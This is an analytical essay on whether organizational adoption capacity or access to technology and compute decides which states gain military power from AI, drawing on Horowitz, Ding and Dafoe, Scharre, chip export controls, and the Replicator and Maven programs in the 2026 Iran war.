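# Does organizational adoption capacity or technology access decide who gains military power from AI?

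## The case that organizations and economies decide: Horowitz, Ding and Dafoe

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort drone video and other intelligence, steer uncrewed vehicles and help commanders plan operations. Scholars and officials disagree about what turns these uses into military power. Some think access to the technology matters most, so the advantage goes to whoever builds the best systems first, owns the most computing power or can copy what others have built. The political scientist Michael Horowitz puts more weight on adoption capacity, meaning whether an armed force can pay for a new way of fighting and reorganize itself around it. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who study technology and international politics, focus on the civilian economy that supplies the armed forces with engineers and equipment.

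Both accounts depend on the difference between an invention, which is a new device or technique, and a military innovation. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) defines a military innovation as a significant change in how a force organizes and fights, meant to get more power out of its resources. By the mid-nineteenth century every country in Europe had railroads, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to work out how to use them together, and its rivals then had to reorganize. In 1940 Germany, France and Britain all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany combined them in blitzkrieg, which could overwhelm another modern army.

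Software is so easy to copy that people can overlook the gap between having it and using it well. Horowitz gives the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted American armed drone. A Reaper that flew itself would look the same from the outside and differ only in its software. A rival that obtained the software would still need people who could check its reliability, commanders who trusted it and an operational plan that used it. Diffusion, the spread of a technology or a way of fighting from its first users to others, can therefore be fast for the software but slow for the skills, trust and plans needed to use it. The slower the whole package spreads, the longer its first user keeps a lead, which strategists call a first-mover advantage.

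### Adoption-capacity theory

Horowitz set out his theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary, a state that wants to adopt an innovation needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organization that can absorb the changes in recruiting, training or operations. The money needed depends on the unit price and on whether the technology has a commercial market, because companies seeking profit copy one another quickly. The organizational demands are greatest when an innovation changes what a force regards as its main job or threatens the standing of the people who run it, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

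Each requirement can be high or low, and the combinations lead to different expectations about who gains.

| Financial cost | Organizational change | What the theory leads one to expect |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Rich leading powers adopt first and stay ahead |
| High | High | Few states adopt; a leading power may stumble and a rich challenger may overtake it |
| Low | High | Young or flexible forces adopt, including armed groups; established ones lag |
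| Low | Low | Almost everyone adopts quickly, and the first user keeps little advantage |

Applying the scheme requires knowing how much organizational capacity a force has. Horowitz proposes several signs of it in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), which applies the theory to terrorist groups. One is spending on research and experiments. Another is the breadth of an organization's "critical task", its own idea of what it is for. The US Army in Vietnam had a narrow idea of its task. It equated success with overwhelming firepower and measured progress by counting bodies, which made counterinsurgency harder to learn. A third sign is age, because older organizations tend to have more layers of command, more people who can block a change and more careers that depend on the existing way of doing things.

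The aircraft carrier is Horowitz's main example of an innovation that required both money and reorganization. Britain's navy invented it in 1918. The British navy was also the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and its officers planned to use carrier aircraft as spotters for them. Japan and the United States, rising naval powers with less invested in battleships, came to see the carrier as a mobile airfield whose planes could strike on their own. This shift was difficult for most navies because the admirals in charge had made their careers on battleships.

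Britain invented the carrier but lost its advantage. Even after the carrier's best use was clear, other navies needed more than the ship to copy it. A crew has to run the ship, launch and recover aircraft, and coordinate with the rest of the fleet. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. When Horowitz wrote in 2018, China's navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent. But carriers are so expensive that only rich and powerful states buy them, so organization decided which navies succeeded among the few that could afford one.

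Horowitz's 2010 book also covers suicide bombing, which costs so little that he could study the effect of organization almost separately from that of cost. He cites an estimate that a bomb costs about $150, so lack of money should not stop any group from using one. Hezbollah, then a new armed movement in Lebanon, began its campaign in November 1982 and became internationally notorious in October 1983, when it bombed the US Marine barracks in Beirut. Groups that wanted to follow had to change whom they recruited and how they trained them, and accept losing members. Al Qaeda in the mid-1990s had money, weapons and committed followers, yet it sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah before it attacked American embassies in East Africa in 1998.

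Three of the most successful older groups, the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and the Basque group ETA, did not adopt suicide bombing in its early years. Only the PLO's Fatah ever did, almost two decades late. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008) compares them to successful companies stuck in their old routines. Horowitz also statistically analyzed terrorist groups from 1968 to 2006. Among religiously motivated groups, very young ones were likely to adopt suicide bombing, and the probability fell sharply with age. Contact with groups that already used it helped to spread it.

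### Does the theory explain success, or only rename it?

A theory of adoption capacity can easily become circular. If the only evidence that a force was able to adopt something is that it did so, then "capacity" explains nothing. To avoid this, Horowitz proposed measuring capacity just before an innovation appears, separately from who later adopts it. In 2018 he conceded that arguments from military culture in particular risk tautology, since it is hard to know whether an organization can adopt a technology until it has tried. He pointed to Emily Goldman's research on the Ottoman Empire as a reason to develop measures of how open a culture is to experimentation.

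Measuring an innovation's demands beforehand is the right remedy, but it only partly solves the problem. Horowitz judged how much change suicide bombing required partly by looking at Hezbollah, the group that made it famous. Hezbollah was young, so he inferred that the tactic suited young organizations. His estimate of the innovation's demands is therefore based partly on the profile of a group that succeeded with it.

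Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli reexamined the same case in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that it does not support the theory. After Horowitz responded, they restated their objections in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015). Horowitz had counted a group's age from its founding to 2006, even if the group had lasted only a year. Of the 41 groups in his data that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when every such group knew of the tactic. The correlation may therefore reflect when a group formed more than how flexible it was. They also objected that Horowitz treated every group that did not adopt the tactic as unable to do so, when some may not have wanted to.

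Gilli and Gilli controlled for motive by adding the number of armored vehicles the enemy state had per hundred soldiers, reasoning that a group has more reason to try unusual tactics against an enemy that is harder to fight. The effect of age then fell short of statistical significance in seven of nine models. Horowitz answered that most suicide attacks hit static targets such as police stations, and that a count of tanks is a poor guide to such targets. His objection is fair, and Gilli and Gilli admit that their measure is imperfect, but their criticism of how he measured age does not depend on it. They accept that organizational obstacles slow the spread of other innovations, including drone warfare, so their criticism weakens the statistical evidence from terrorism but does not affect the carrier case.

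### What Horowitz expected of AI

In his 2018 article Horowitz compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, as an enabler with many uses. Some uses are much easier to adopt than others. Software that picks out objects in drone footage, the purpose of the Pentagon's Project Maven, speeds up work that analysts already do and threatens nobody's rank. Replacing a small number of crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would affect what a service buys, whom it promotes and which careers lead to the top. He considered the world's leading military power especially likely to resist such changes, because a force that believes it is ahead has trouble arguing for disruption.

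The article describes two scenarios for the spread of military AI but does not forecast how fast it will spread. In one, the algorithms that armed forces need are very similar to commercial ones. Companies copy each other, researchers publish their methods, and firms in countries such as Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore lead or follow closely. No country then keeps a lead in quality for long, so rivals compete on quantity and on how well they design their forces, training and plans around tools they all have.

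In the other scenario, the most important military uses have no civilian counterpart. Horowitz's main candidate is software that coordinates a battle at machine speed. Such systems also need more protection against hacking and deception than civilian products do. A rival would have to steal the technology or develop it from scratch, so competition would stay among the existing great powers and early adopters would keep larger advantages. A great power that failed to adapt would also lose more.

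Horowitz's theory includes access to technology by treating computing power as a financial cost of adopting AI. Training an advanced algorithm takes a great deal of hardware, while running the finished product takes far less. If most countries' companies could not afford the hardware, Horowitz expected AI to spread only slowly, through trade, agreements between governments or espionage. He disagrees with those who expect computing power to produce a decisive lead about which requirement most armed forces will fail to meet. He thought organization would be the harder one. Even if the United States, China and Russia ended up with similar AI, he expected the way they used it to matter most. In another essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he leaned further towards expecting AI to spread quickly and argued that its general-purpose character will limit first-mover advantages in most areas.

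Horowitz's 2018 article dealt only with narrow AI, meaning systems built for a single task such as playing the board game Go, and this limitation has become more important with time. A current model can write code, interpret images and draft plans. Getting many capabilities in one purchase may lower their cost, but an armed force still has to reorganize each kind of work separately.

### Electricity as a precedent

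In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) also compare AI to electricity but reach a different forecast. They borrow from economists the concept of a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, comes to be used almost everywhere and delivers its full benefits only when related technologies change too. The usual example is the electrified factory. As Ding and Dafoe (2021) recount in an earlier version of the paper, a factory that merely swapped its steam engine for an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came after factories gave each machine its own motor.

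They expect this sort of technology to change armed forces across many activities, partly through the industry that supplies them, and only after a long delay. Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, electrically fired guns, telephones and radio, rather than the battlefield electric shocks and rays of destruction that observers predicted in the 1880s and 1890s. In the dreadnought, the new battleship of the early twentieth century, electrical communications and range finders let officers control all the heavy guns from one place. Electricity also made mass production possible. American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined.

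The delay had human as well as technical causes. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully. Senior officers opposed it because they thought it threatened their authority on board, since it let officials on land interfere with a captain's command. Horowitz's theory describes this kind of obstacle, so the two accounts overlap here more than the dispute between them might suggest.

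Ding and Dafoe disagree with Horowitz about who benefits. They argue that a general-purpose technology favors armed forces with close ties to a strong civilian industry in that technology. Civilian uses far outnumber military ones, so most of the talent and investment is outside the armed forces. Private industry can also attract skilled workers with higher pay. In the years before 1914, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants roughly $40 a month, while civilians with similar skills could make about $100. The Army had also wired its coastal forts for direct current while civilian industry was moving to alternating current. Maintaining a separate system grew expensive, and the Army eventually switched to the civilian standard.

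Their main test compares Britain with Russia. Britain had a large electrical industry and used its engineers to build wireless communications and intercept German signals. Russia's electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians could not encrypt their messages properly, and the Germans learned the Russian marching orders and took about 100,000 prisoners.

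The Russian military had sponsored research, trained scientists and subsidized domestic firms, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russian industry relied on foreign suppliers for high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, and could not make its own when the war cut off imports.

Ding and Dafoe use submarines to test whether Russia failed with electricity because it was poorer than Britain or because its armed forces were worse at adopting anything new. The submarine arrived in the same period and was also disruptive, but it had few uses outside naval warfare and so was not a general-purpose technology. If either explanation were right, Russia should have lagged about as badly in submarines, but it did not. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and in 1912 it launched the first submarine that could lay mines.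 British submarines sank 15 merchant vessels in total in the Baltic, and Russia's Bars class sank eight there in 1916 and 1917.

The comparison is useful but imperfect. Submarines ran on electric batteries when submerged, and according to the 2021 version, Russia depended on Germany for submarine engines. Horowitz's theory could also explain the result, because a small submarine force needs only a small group of specialists, whereas electrical communications require the whole army to change its habits. The case supports the idea that civilian industry matters, but organization may have mattered as much.

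### Why Ding and Dafoe doubt that AI will level the field

The political scientist Daniel Drezner has argued that general-purpose technologies narrow the gap between leaders and laggards, because private companies spread them quickly and the fixed costs are low. Ding and Dafoe attribute a similar view to Horowitz, while acknowledging that he also named forces that work the other way, such as the cost of computing. They reply that adopting a technology takes more than acquiring it. An army that bought one electric generator, for example, had not electrified. By the same reasoning, an army that downloads a capable AI model has taken one step in a process that extends to communications, logistics, intelligence and the factories that supply them. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to reinforce the existing order if the countries with the strongest armed forces also have the strongest civilian AI industries.

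They therefore take the unusual view that a broad base of AI engineers who can adapt general models to particular military jobs matters more than star researchers or the most advanced systems. Ding (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership*, extends the idea to whole economies. He argues that spreading a general-purpose technology throughout an economy does more to help a great power rise than dominating new, fast-growing industries, which most accounts stress. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book on the subject, that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would overtake the United States through its dominance in consumer electronics and semiconductors. But Ding and Dafoe calculate that the United States had nearly twice Japan's rate of computer use between 2000 and 2005.

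A strong civilian industry helps an armed force only if the two work well together. In a separate paper, Ding traces military accidents to how forces acquire software, often from contractors and with limited input from the people who will operate it. His cases include the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the Patriot missile batteries that fired on friendly forces in 2003. He looks for the causes of each in design decisions made long before the event. Organization therefore matters even for a country with excellent programmers, because it can still buy software badly.

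Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that electricity is a single case. AI differs from it in important ways, including the ability of some systems to act autonomously, and military competition today may not resemble that of 1914. Their dates are especially uncertain. Counting from the machine learning advances of the early 2010s, they calculate that AI's full military effects could take until around the 2050s if it follows electricity's timetable. But electricity needed power stations, wiring and rebuilt factories, while much AI reaches its users over existing computers and networks. The 2021 version also cites evidence that the wait for large productivity gains has shortened from one general-purpose technology to the next. A long delay would give rivals decades to train engineers and reform their armed forces, while a short one would make the technology and computing power a country had at the start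 matter much more.

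## The case that an early lead or computing power decides

Many political leaders of the late 2010s expected one country to win a race for AI, whereas Horowitz expected adoption to be the hard part. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", though he added that he did not want any country to have a monopoly. That July, China's government had published a national plan to build a first-mover advantage in AI and make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Mark Esper, then US defense secretary, said in 2019 that the first nation to harness AI would have a decisive advantage on the battlefield for many years.

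In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote that AI could change national security as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft and computers had. They predicted that delivery drones would give weak states and armed groups cheap long-range precision strike, that convincing forgeries of audio and video would become easy to make, and that software would take over much of the skilled labor in cyberattacks.

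The specific predictions have held up well, but so far no country has turned an early start into a lasting lead. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Losing the War of the Future*, Paul Scharre (2026), a former Pentagon official who studies military technology, writes that Chinese models trail the leading American ones by only a few months. China had planned to move first, but it got this close by following quickly. Allen and Chan's predictions about drones and automated hacking also described weak actors catching up, so their accuracy is more evidence against a lasting lead than for one.

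### How a small lead could become decisive

The current argument for an early lead relies on AI that does AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought it plausible that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher. A company could then run millions of copies day and night and fit perhaps a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The result would be superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. A country only months ahead when this began could end up with a lead equal to many years of progress at the earlier pace.

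Aschenbrenner illustrates the military consequences with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons two or three decades more modern destroyed a very large Iraqi army and lost few soldiers. He thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even threaten nuclear forces through sensors that find hidden submarines and missile launchers or drones that disable them. If he is right, adoption capacity would matter less, because AI systems that design weapons, write software and run robotic factories would spare a force much of the human reorganization that Horowitz considers difficult.

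Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang agree in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that automated research could produce such a lead, but they doubt that rivals would let anyone reach it. A state that expected a rival to gain this much power would have good reason to sabotage the project first, by hacking its data centers or, if necessary, bombing them. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They also want governments to track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material.

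There is now direct evidence that AI speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from August to October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He calculates that, on a naive extrapolation, AI would fully drive its own improvement in less than a year.

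Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also concerns tasks with clear goals, which many military problems lack. Even so, the first step of Aschenbrenner's argument looks much stronger than it did when he wrote.

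Acceleration widens a lead only if rivals do not match it. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and doubles its pace. If its rival keeps to the old pace, after a year the gap equals eighteen months of progress at the old rate. If the rival also doubles its pace, the gap in ability stays the same, but the rival needs only three months to cover it. METR's figures do not establish that Anthropic has kept its acceleration to itself. METR's estimate of the speedup fell to 1.4 times when it included all developers' models, and METR suggested that the difference might come from how the benchmarks measure Anthropic's models.

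Followers have kept up so far, partly by learning from the leaders' published methods and released models. This may become harder, because a developer that used its strongest system only for its own research would give rivals less to copy. Anthropic said it redacted some information because publishing it could accelerate other developers, so it evidently thinks it has something worth keeping secret.

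Horowitz disputes the last step of the argument, from better AI to military power. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, he said this step equates a technical breakthrough with government adoption, and that the history of military innovation contradicts this. He worries that American companies will lead the world in AI while bureaucracy and budgeting rules hold back the government, and that China may get the technology later but adopt it faster. He also doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, will arrive at one identifiable moment.

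His reply is convincing for anything a force has to build, test and learn to use. It is less convincing against Aschenbrenner's claim that AI will do much of that work itself. No earlier technology could help with its own adoption in this way, so history is a weaker guide to AI than it was to aircraft carriers.

Horowitz also doubts that the preventive attacks Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect would happen. To strike in peacetime, a government would have to believe that AGI was a finish line and that coming second was worthless. It would also need to know what to hit and when. A leader with any doubts would have reason to try to catch up instead of starting a war with a nuclear power.

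Nuclear weapons limit what even a large lead could achieve. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection Horowitz co-edited, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defense. Nobody could test such a strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, randomize its movements or disconnect systems from outside networks. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly feared a disarming strike might still attack to prevent it.

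### Cyber operations as the hardest case for the adoption view

A cyberattack is mostly software, so a better model might be useful as soon as someone runs it, without new ships, new units or changes in who gets promoted. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was close to a test of this idea. The company announced it on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public because of its hacking ability. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies through its Project Glasswing program so that they could secure their software first.

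The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a step up over earlier leading models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. But the institute could not determine whether the model could do meaningful damage to well-defended ones, the journalist Tom Quinn reported.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished exploiting software flaws from finding them. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 at exploiting flaws (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Twenty-one notable organizations recorded 262 percent more serious vulnerabilities in May than their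 2025 baseline, but companies were also spending much more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned.

The restriction did not last long. On June 9, two months after the announcement, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Versions without such safeguards may take longer to appear. Scharre cites an estimate by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, that the best cyber capabilities of April 2026 would be openly available within 12 to 18 months.

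A seven-month lead could matter a great deal in cyber operations, because an attacker could use a new capability before defenders had fixed their systems. To that extent, access decides who gains military power. But the company that owned the model gave defenders the head start, and an armed force would have needed more than the model to exploit the lead. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that people overestimate "magic cyber weapons" that can instantly open any network. He cited Stuxnet, the sabotage program aimed at Iran's nuclear facilities, as a very difficult operation. A military attack usually has to reach a particular system at a particular time, which takes intelligence about the target and coordination with other forces.

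The episode is weaker evidence against Horowitz's theory than it first appears. For a force that already has a cyber command, switching to a better model costs little and requires little organizational change, so he would expect the advantage to be brief. If one developer kept such a model to itself for years, that would be stronger evidence against his theory.

### Why computing power might matter more than the best model

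Another argument for access is based on compute, the chips and data centers needed to train and run AI models, and requires no sudden leap in ability. A rival can copy a model much more easily than a chip factory. Production of the most advanced chips depends on a few suppliers in the United States, Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands. The United States uses this dependence to limit China's access, through export controls, to both the chips and the machines that make them.

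Horowitz's point that running AI takes far less hardware than training it still holds for a single copy. But an armed force may want thousands of copies working at once, and each uses computing power every time it reads an image or drafts a plan. If two countries have the same model, the one with five times as many chips can do roughly five times as much work with it. Scharre compares computing power to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age.

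Captain Kyle Dotterrer, an Army research scientist, makes a similar argument for West Point's Modern War Institute. Turning a general model into a tool for logistics or target recognition takes repeated experiments, and using it in operations takes continuous computing. He also points out that a ship or forward base without a network connection cannot use a data center in Virginia. A country's total computing power is therefore a poor guide to what its forces can run in the field.

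The controls do little to stop distillation, because it doesn't require any chips to cross a border. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, cheaply copying much of its ability. Scharre writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all caught foreign competitors extracting information from their models on a large scale. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make copying unnecessary for many users. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best of them trailed the leading models by only three months.

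Better algorithms also reduce the need for hardware. Dotterrer writes that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer with a ninth of the leader's computing power could reproduce today's best result in about two years without copying anything.

But a copied model still needs chips to run on. A Chinese company that distills an American model gets most of the model's ability, without the data centers needed for millions of people or thousands of military units to use it. Chip controls should therefore limit how much AI China can use more than how good its best models are. The Chinese military's continuing demand for US-designed chips suggests that the quantity matters.

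### How consistently the United States has restricted chips

The controls began in October 2022, and the Biden administration tightened them in steps. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It had also halted exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to meet the export limits, in April 2025, but allowed them again three months later, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

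In December 2025 the White House agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the administration approved the chip for sale. The chips went through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Dotterrer considers the decision to allow the sales a significant erosion of the American advantage, since 18 of the world's 20 largest AI chip clusters then relied mainly on chips of the H200's generation.

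Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China at first. A senior US commerce official told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China also required its own import licenses, which it granted case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries under these licenses came in August and that each buyer had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

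Nvidia's chip sales to China then rose before stopping. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in its third quarter. On November 17 the company said it was no longer shipping them.

Chinese companies could also use American chips remotely by renting time in data centers abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls (BIS, 2026).

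According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is the combined processing power of roughly 760 H200s, which is small for an AI data center. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

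As of early December the rule is in force, but the department is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Data centers that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have until mid-February to get a license. The rule also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. Policy has changed so often that nobody can say with confidence what four years of steady controls would have achieved.

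### Scharre's combination of access and adoption

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre argues that countries compete over data, compute, talent and institutions, which gives both access and organization a role. He doubts that China's large population gives it a decisive advantage in data, because data collected for one purpose is often useless for another. Pictures of faces, for example, cannot be used to train software to find submarines. Compute is easier for governments to control because chips are physical goods with few suppliers.

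AI talent can move between countries, and the American advantage in it has shrunk. Dotterrer cites figures from the research group MacroPolo on where top AI researchers work. In 2019 American institutions employed 59 percent of them and Chinese institutions 11 percent. Three years later the American share was down to 42 percent and the Chinese share had reached 28 percent. Institutions, including armed forces and the agencies that buy their equipment, have to turn data, chips and engineers into something soldiers can use, a point on which Scharre largely agrees with Horowitz.

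In the 2026 essay, Scharre expects China's military to have models as capable as American ones within months. He also expects other armed forces and armed groups to get similar tools. Commercial AI spreads faster than a military can absorb it, so he thinks adopting it first matters more than inventing it first. He cites Stephen Biddle's study of land wars from 1956 to 1992, which found an average gap of less than three years between opponents' military technology. If most wars involve such small gaps, differences in how forces use their equipment can matter more.

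Scharre nevertheless wants stricter controls. He would reinstate the ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, work with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict more chipmaking equipment, and impose sanctions on Chinese companies that illicitly distill American models. He does not expect this to restore lasting superiority. He writes that the United States might at best stretch a three-month lead to eighteen months, which is more a goal than a forecast, and use the time to experiment and reorganize its forces.

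Eighteen months is enough for some changes. After Defense Secretary Robert Gates made armored vehicles a priority in 2007, the US military fielded 10,000 of them in about a year and a half, which Scharre cites to show that it can move quickly. But buying vehicles requires much less reorganization than adopting the drone swarms he describes, which he thinks will require decentralized command. Changes of that kind can be as slow as the US Navy's adoption of radio. A force that had already started to reorganize could do a lot with an extra eighteen months, but one that had not would probably still be deciding how to change its command structure when its rivals caught up.

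## Can large militaries use the AI they have? The United States, China and Israel

The United States, China and Israel all have good access to AI, so large differences in what their armed forces get from it must come partly from something else. Results differ even within the US military, where the Pentagon tried to field thousands of small autonomous drones and largely failed, while a targeting program called Maven spread through its commands.

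### Why Replicator delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands

The Biden administration launched Replicator in 2023 and promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that the program had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblades, small drones that crash into their targets and cost roughly $100,000 each. Most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

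Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy for much of the shortfall. The program had no separate budget line, which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, presented as a way to avoid creating new bureaucracy. The military services funded it instead and made the team use their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, so some of the officers deciding may have lacked the technical expertise. One office then managed the Switchblade's airframe while another managed its munition. Units received the drones without new doctrine for fighting with them.

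Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, using autonomous drones as his case.

| Barrier | An example from the study |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions |
| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as assistants to helicopter pilots |
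| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices shared responsibility for one Replicator weapon |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals |
| Testing and evaluation requirements | The Navy's Fire Scout drone first flew a year after the 2012 contract but did not get clearance for operations until 2019 |
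| Integration complexities | A warship captain fighting the Houthis in 2024 put off an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat |
| Oversight constraints | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s waited up to an hour for permission to strike |

The cultural barrier comes closest to what Horowitz's theory describes. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired Apache helicopters with drones, and its commander said this raised mission success from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this with the Shadow, an aging reconnaissance drone that could not fly in winds the Apache could handle. Some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. The Army still kept the program until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

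The study draws on both Horowitz and Ding and set out to catalog barriers, so it is not an independent test of their theories. It also gives access a larger role than the bureaucratic explanation suggests. One manufacturer told the researcher that drone components cost 100 times more in the United States because weapons makers there cannot use Chinese parts. Even if Replicator had been perfectly organized, it would still have had trouble buying thousands of cheap drones from American factories.

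### Maven and the war with Iran

Maven began in 2017 as software for finding objects in drone video. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. Researchers call such software a decision-support system because it sorts information and suggests targets or plans to the people who decide. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised the number to 5,000.

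The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

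In 2018 Horowitz used Maven as an example of AI that is easy to adopt, so both Maven's success and Replicator's failure fit his theory. Still, Maven needed nine years, a contract with a ceiling above $1 billion and a major war to reach this scale.

The reported capacity was far greater than the military's rate of strikes. Thirteen thousand strikes in 38 days is about 340 a day, while at 5,000 targets a day the military would have processed the whole list in under three days. The comparison is rough because officials have not explained exactly what "processing" a target includes. But after the first day, something other than Maven's speed probably limited the campaign, such as the supply of weapons and aircraft or the number of targets worth hitting.

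Faster targeting has not produced a strategic victory. In July, the American commander in the region told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the target list, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. In late November, Iran was still striking American forces and few oil tankers were risking the trip through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Steckler compares the number of strikes to the number of bombs dropped on Vietnam, which was also a poor measure of success.

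The war is an imperfect test of what Maven adds to military power, because software for finding targets can't ensure that war aims are sensible, and the campaign might have gone worse without Maven. But the war is evidence against Esper's prediction that the first country to harness AI would have a decisive advantage, because the United States had more AI than Iran and used it on a large scale from the first day.

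One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school in Minab. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Steckler puts it at more than 175 children and teachers. American officials have told reporters that outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI contributed, but the Pentagon has not released its investigation. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, warned that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can produce the same kind of error faster. A better model might not have helped if nobody had updated the intelligence it used.

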